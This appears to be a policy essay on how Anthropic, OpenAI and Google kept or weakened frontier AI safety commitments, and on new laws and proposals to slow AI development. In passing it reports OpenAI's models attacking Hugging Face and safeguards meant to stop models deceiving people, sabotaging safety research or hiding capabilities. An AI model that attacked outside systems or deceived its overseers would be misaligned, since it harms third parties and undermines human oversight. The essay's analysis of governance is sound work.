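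Suppose three companies are about to build highly capable models. Anthropic and one rival have strong safeguards, and the third has almost none. Anthropic has no clear lead and not all of its competitors are careful, so neither promise applies and it has no duty to delay. Anthropic judges for itself whether the conditions apply, and it admits that it often won't have enough information about its rivals to know.

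After readers asked, Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it could still pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so. Its executives would make that decision, as they could have without any policy.

### Was the old promise worth keeping?

Williams and Freund reacted badly to the new policy at first but came to see it more favorably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they considered it better to be honest about that than to leave in place a promise nobody would honor. They also valued the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must explain every three to six months why it considers the dangers of its models acceptable. The reports cover some models the company uses only internally.

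But they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have brought public criticism and perhaps government action, but reporting that the danger is high and justifying the release anyway probably won't have the same effect. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the new reports, and noted that Anthropic would largely be evaluating its own work.

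METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had seen a draft. Its policy director, Chris Painter, told Time that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods of assessing danger weren't keeping up with the models. He feared that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, without any single moment that caused alarm.

The old exception already dealt with much of the competition argument, plausible as that argument is. Anthropic could have kept the promise and used the exception once a careless rival caught up, provided it identified that rival and made a serious case to the American government for regulation. The new policy replaces strict safeguards with weaker ones as the default, so Anthropic now needs a reason to strengthen them, where before it needed a reason to loosen them.

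The change also bears on the idea of a race to the top, in which rivals adopt a careful leader's standards. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that published similar policies after Anthropic's, and some adopted filters against biological weapons. These companies copied the parts they could adopt without much harm to their business. Anthropic then dropped the part that would have harmed its own business most, because it couldn't rely on its rivals to make the same commitment. This is strong evidence that setting an example wasn't enough.

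### OpenAI's rules for rivals and "Critical" models

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

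These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's old exception, because the rival must have released its system and OpenAI must announce what it is doing. OpenAI isn't publicly known to have used the clause. Google DeepMind's 2025 policy also made some protections depend on whether other developers adopted them. By the spring of 2026, all three companies could cite their rivals as a reason to do less.

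The framework has two danger levels, High and Critical, but OpenAI hadn't decided what safeguards a Critical model would need. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had said it would update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI had also promised to review it at least once a year, but in September 2026 it was still using the version from April 2025.

OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, as its safety framework required. It said that month that it would update the framework to take account of Astra and the attack on Hugging Face, but it had not done so when it confirmed Astra's Critical rating. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI improvised the safeguards it used, including isolated test environments and tighter network access.

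Writing the standard earlier would have been difficult, since nobody knew exactly what a Critical model would be like. Anthropic gave a similar reason for leaving its higher safety levels blank. But waiting meant that OpenAI was deciding how much safety was enough while it had a valuable model ready to launch. A standard written in 2025 might have been less precise, but OpenAI would have been under less pressure to write one that Astra could meet.

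Even OpenAI's written rules could be unclear. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company had rated High for hacking ability, without safeguards that its safety framework required. OpenAI, which had written the rule and was also interpreting it, replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the rule covered only models that could also work independently for long periods.

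### Google's late safety report

Google's dispute was over a promise that was much easier to keep. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish safety policies, to be open about how they carried them out, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. Google had also promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish safety reports on major new models.

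Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on March 25, 2025, and within days people could use it for free. It published a six-page summary of the model's safety on April 16 and a fuller report at the end of that month. Google called the early release experimental and said it would publish a full report once the model was generally available. In August, 60 British legislators signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied.

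Nobody has shown that the model was unsafe, and Google had tested it before release. But when millions of people can use a model, the public needs safety information just as urgently even if the company calls the model experimental. Publishing the report on time would have burdened Google far less than delaying the launch. The late report suggests that companies break even promises that are easy to keep if nobody can enforce them.

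### Measuring compliance

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies' public disclosures against the eight commitments that companies made to the White House from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The companies averaged only 17% for protecting their models from theft, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

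A company that had excellent security but never described it would also have scored zero, so the study is better evidence about openness than about security. But a company is under little pressure to keep a promise that outsiders can't check.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, publishes a broader index. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using mostly public information and a survey that five of the companies answered. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Mistral objected that the method penalizes companies that let customers download and adapt their models.

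The reviewers included prominent critics of AI companies, and a different panel might have given higher grades. They also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause development at dangerous thresholds. That finding depends less on opinion than the grades do, because anyone can compare the old and new policies. OpenAI nevertheless restricted work on Astra the following month, so a weakened commitment can still have some force.

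Neither the study nor the index considers how burdensome a promise is to keep. There are seven fairly clear cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The developers kept three promises that were somewhat burdensome: Anthropic's level 3 safeguards, OpenAI's biological safeguards and OpenAI's restrictions on Astra. Anthropic dropped its promises to pause and to define tests a level ahead. OpenAI didn't write its Critical safeguards in time, and Google published its report late.

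Seven cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and the companies may have quietly kept other promises. But the three they kept required computing power and, for Astra, a delay of some weeks. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, the only one that could have made a developer lose its place among the leaders.

### Anthropic reaches its own threshold

Version 3.0 kept the threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Anthropic can meet it with a model that could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. It can also meet it by observing or expecting twice the normal rate of progress in AI capabilities, if automation is plausibly responsible for much of the increase and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

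Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year triples the computing power used in training and makes the training methods three times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold gain. To double that rate, a company would need an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a single year. Making researchers twice as productive wouldn't be enough, because other things can hold progress back.

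Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July 2026, each time ruling out easier ways of meeting the threshold. Under the July version, for instance, AI that dramatically speeds up research doesn't meet the threshold if other factors slow progress by the same amount. Anthropic said it was clarifying what it had always meant, and the eventual result suggests that it wasn't simply trying to avoid the threshold.

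In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. The unpublished version of its report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and that the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which read the unpublished version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one set of figures. At that rate, a company falls about 11 days short of making two years' progress in one.

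Anthropic's public statement was therefore accurate but gave readers little idea of how close the call was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but METR thought the company might plausibly have crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

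METR published a broader study the same day, estimating that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausibly, roughly 1.3 to 3 times as fast) and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders can't settle whether it had. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

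Outside review has still improved since the spring. In May METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the report. In October Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers another part of the August report. They write that Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no cuts. In November METR could at least tell readers when Anthropic had removed something important.

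### What changed when Anthropic met the threshold

On November 10, five days after METR's reviews, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The disclosure was in an amendment to the company's prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement. Anthropic's disclosure wasn't entirely voluntary, because securities law penalizes companies that mislead investors in such documents.

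Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more, but it didn't announce a pause. Its policy calls for ambitious security research and systematic checks of its models' behavior. It also calls for keeping records of all critical AI development and having other AI systems search them for signs of misconduct by people or models. Anthropic had already launched the security projects by April, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October it finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological filters, almost three months early.

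The most concrete new duty is outside review. If a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic removes important information from the public version, Anthropic must give an independent reviewer a nearly complete copy, and the reviewer must publish an assessment. The reviewer can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the LTBT must approve the choice. The rule requires this only once a model crosses the capability threshold. The day before the disclosure, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't crossed it.

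Anthropic hasn't publicly said that either of its remaining conditions for a delay applies. In early December, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of the policy as current.

The version in force until February was stricter. It required, at a minimum, security designed to stop foreign governments from stealing any model that dramatically accelerated AI progress. With such a model, Anthropic would have had to meet that standard, use the exception for when rivals were careless, or pause. A pause in November would have been very expensive, because the company completed its stock market listing ten days after disclosing that it had met the threshold.

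## What does law now require, and what will developers not do alone?

When developers first wrote frontier safety policies, a company that broke its own policy risked criticism but no penalty under any AI law. That changed in stages. The European Union's duties for makers of general-purpose AI models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until August 2, 2026, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first law of its kind in the United States and a milder version of the bill the governor vetoed in 2024.

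For American developers, January 1, 2026, is the best date for the end of the purely voluntary period. Anthropic restricted Mythos and OpenAI delayed Astra after that date, although SB 53 itself did not order any company to hold back a model.

### Rules that companies write for themselves

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies mainly to companies that develop the largest models and earn more than $500 million a year. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The framework must describe how the company sets danger thresholds, chooses safeguards and reviews both before a release. It must also describe the "internal governance practices" that ensure the company does these things.

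The company decides what those practices are. It could let a committee of outsiders make the final decision on every launch, or it could require only a manager's signature. It can also weaken the framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

SB 53 does more to get information to directors. A large developer must let its safety staff report catastrophic dangers anonymously, and must share the reports at least once a quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. This could help a safety board that relies on executives for information. But OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face within weeks of the first warnings, so a quarterly summary might have reached the directors too late.

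New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies most of California's framework rules. As amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), it gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also creates a state office that can add reporting rules. Large developers will have to file a disclosure statement with that office before they operate in the state.

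European regulators have more power. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists their new powers to demand documents, test models and order a company to reduce a risk. They can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to a news report republished by Rep. Lieu's office. Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* suggests that the first months of enforcement will decide whether developers take the code seriously or treat it as "a voluntary gesture."

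| Law | When it applies | What the company must do | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 1, 2026 | Follow its own published framework and show directors safety reports from staff | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Follow its own published framework and file a disclosure statement | $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one |
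| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2, 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks, and answer regulators' requests | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. At Anthropic's revenue rate in the second quarter of 2026, the company earns $1 million in about 12 minutes and 3% of its annual turnover in about 11 days. Both states had considered larger fines. California legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a State Assembly analysis, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York reduced its penalties from $10 million and $30 million.

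Neither state law requires a company to have a safety board or to give one a veto. The European rules don't seem to require a veto either, since the document OpenAI wrote to comply with them doesn't contain one. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) gets its power to halt a release from the company's own resolution and its agreements with two attorneys general. SB 53 also doesn't let California block a launch. The state's attorney general can only sue for a fine afterwards.

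SB 53 may have a larger effect through company law. Delaware judges treat a risky but lawful launch as a business decision, which is why Boeing's stockholders lost their second case. A developer that ignores its published framework now breaks California law, and directors who knowingly approve this could breach their duty of loyalty. Stockholders would have a stronger claim than Boeing's stockholders did, but they would still have to prove what the directors knew. Because ignoring the framework is now illegal, a company's lawyers have a good reason to avoid making firm promises in it.

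### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI wrote its Preparedness Framework before these laws and last revised it in April 2025. It restricted work on Astra under this voluntary policy. On May 28, 2026, the company added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designed to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of SB 53 and the European code. OpenAI names the newer document as its official framework under California law, so that is the one it can be fined for breaking.

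Not For Private Gain calls it "watered-down" and lists four commitments that it lacks:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (for compliance) |
|---|---|---|
| A model with Critical abilities | Stop further development until safeguards exist | No equivalent rule |
| Outside testing | Work with third parties | OpenAI "may" ask for outside input |
| Safety Advisory Group | Responsible for judging dangers and safeguards | Makes recommendations |
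| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Covered only in some cases |

The first difference matters most. If OpenAI had continued with Astra without restrictions in August 2026, it would have broken the Preparedness Framework, but California would have struggled to find a rule in the newer document that OpenAI had broken. OpenAI kept its stronger promise, though SB 53 does not seem to have required it to.

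The newer framework has one firm rule, that OpenAI will not release a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, using its own "holistic judgment." The company's lawyers oversee changes to the framework, and the SSC receives important changes "for oversight," which does not clearly include the right to reject them. The newer framework also adds the danger that a model will manipulate people on a large scale, though OpenAI describes its work on this as exploratory.

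OpenAI (2026) describes the two documents differently. It says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond current law, while the newer text explains how the company meets its legal duties. This division is reasonable, since a company experimenting with ambitious safeguards may not want to risk a fine each time it changes them. OpenAI still can't freely ignore the Preparedness Framework, because SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

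Still, the comparison supports the critics' main point. Once California made companies' frameworks enforceable, OpenAI wrote one that promised less. If a law punishes companies for breaking promises but doesn't specify what they must promise, they will tend to promise less.

### Did GPT-5.3-Codex break California's law?

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on February 5, 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI had skipped safeguards it had voluntarily promised was therefore also a claim that it had broken the law. According to Fortune (2026), the safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do.

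OpenAI replied that its safety report for the release had clarified that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) weakens that answer somewhat, since it advertises the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks," although a long coding task under a user's supervision may not count as independent work under the framework.

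Only California's attorney general can bring a case, so the Midas Project's claim remains an accusation. Even if it is right, the fine for one violation would be at most $1 million. The dispute is about a sentence that OpenAI wrote for its own use and then had to defend as if it were a statute. OpenAI published its narrower compliance framework less than four months later. Nobody has shown that the dispute caused this, but by then the company had learned that loose wording could lead to an accusation of breaking the law.

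### "Pacing the Frontier"

In the summer of 2026, people inside the companies began to ask for a different kind of law. On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier." Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories, who included senior executives, asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

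OpenAI supported the statement as a company and said the world would at some point need to pace AI's progress. Mowshowitz, writing as TheZvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argued that this would take cooperation between companies and eventually between governments, and that it would be too late to start preparing once the need was obvious. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly, but all end up worse off when everyone does so.

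By September the chief executives also supported slowing down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the four biggest AI developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, after Dario Amodei had called for one.

On November 30, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with five parts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. He opposes a general pause because he thinks that it is infeasible, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that developers can build powerful AI safely if they take enough time.

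The essay also defends the race to the top with a story about hiring. When recruits tell Amodei that they chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This pressure may well lead companies to publish research or test models more carefully. But Amodei would have less need of a law to make his rivals slow down if the same pressure could do that too.

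### Fourteen days alone, sixty to ninety together

Anthropic announced two voluntary steps with the essay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one, and that it is delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, when it learns from an enormous amount of data.

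The delay is the more substantial sacrifice, because a developer that pauses training can lose part of its lead. Anthropic's management called it the company's own choice, and no law is known to have required it. But the Democrats had just won control of Congress, and new AI laws looked more likely than they had for years. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. They may have risen for other reasons, but investors showed little sign of alarm. Nobody can yet say whether the delay will last, since it isn't due to end until January.

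Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Without such a law, Anthropic will wait about a sixth to a quarter of that time. The gap is a rough measure of the problem that economists describe with race models, and it is consistent with how Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February.

Anthropic's prospectus gives a reason for the gap, which is that the company's business plan depends on using AI to build better AI. A long wait would damage that plan if only Anthropic had to wait. If every competitor had to wait too, Anthropic would lose time but keep most of its competitive position.

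### Who would gain from a slowdown?

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, sees such proposals as self-serving. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to and to stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He opposes a system of government approvals and would rely on product liability to discipline developers. Constantin notes that Europe's strict liability rules for AI start on December 9, 2026. Axios later reported that Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," meaning regulation that an industry shapes to suit itself.

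Sacks has a point about incentives. If a new law required $50 million a year of audits, a company earning $40 billion could easily afford them, but a start-up might never launch. A compulsory wait could also protect the leading companies from competition with one another. But the state laws already exempt developers with less than $500 million in revenue from most duties, and a limit on the pace of developing the most powerful models would restrain the leaders first. Sacks's alternative also has a gap, because a company liable for a catastrophe can't pay more in damages than it owns.

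Some people who want regulation share his suspicion of the companies. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is necessary, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Anthropic's private lobbying gave these critics evidence. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators wouldn't have needed a license, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If a model could plan attacks on electricity networks, officials might have had to wait until an attack was close before blocking it. The bill would also have overridden some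 state laws. Anthropic called this part "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

In June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) called for a national framework based on what state laws have in common. OpenAI had published its document for complying with California's law six days earlier, so a national law of that kind might require little more than the company was already doing.

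### An admission or a bargaining position?

The calls for a slowdown look like both an admission and a bid for good publicity. The admission is hard to dismiss because Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait than the one it considers necessary for the industry, even though its leaders have argued for years that a careful company can raise everyone's standards. A company that wanted only good publicity could have published the essay and still trained its next model on schedule.

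A company can sincerely want a law and still try to write one that suits it. The leaked bill is better evidence of Anthropic's bargaining position than the essay, since Anthropic drafted it for legislators and didn't expect the public to read it. Amodei's November proposals were tougher in some respects, but they were only an outline. A better test will be whether the companies' lobbyists support or try to weaken a specific bill in Congress that would let officials stop a profitable launch.

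Developers could also do more without waiting for Congress or their rivals. Anthropic could let its trustees delay a launch, though using that power might be expensive, and OpenAI could publish when and why the SSC asked for its two delays. Amodei's five principles would put evaluators inside the companies and give governments more control over the pace of development, but none is about strengthening a company's own safety board.
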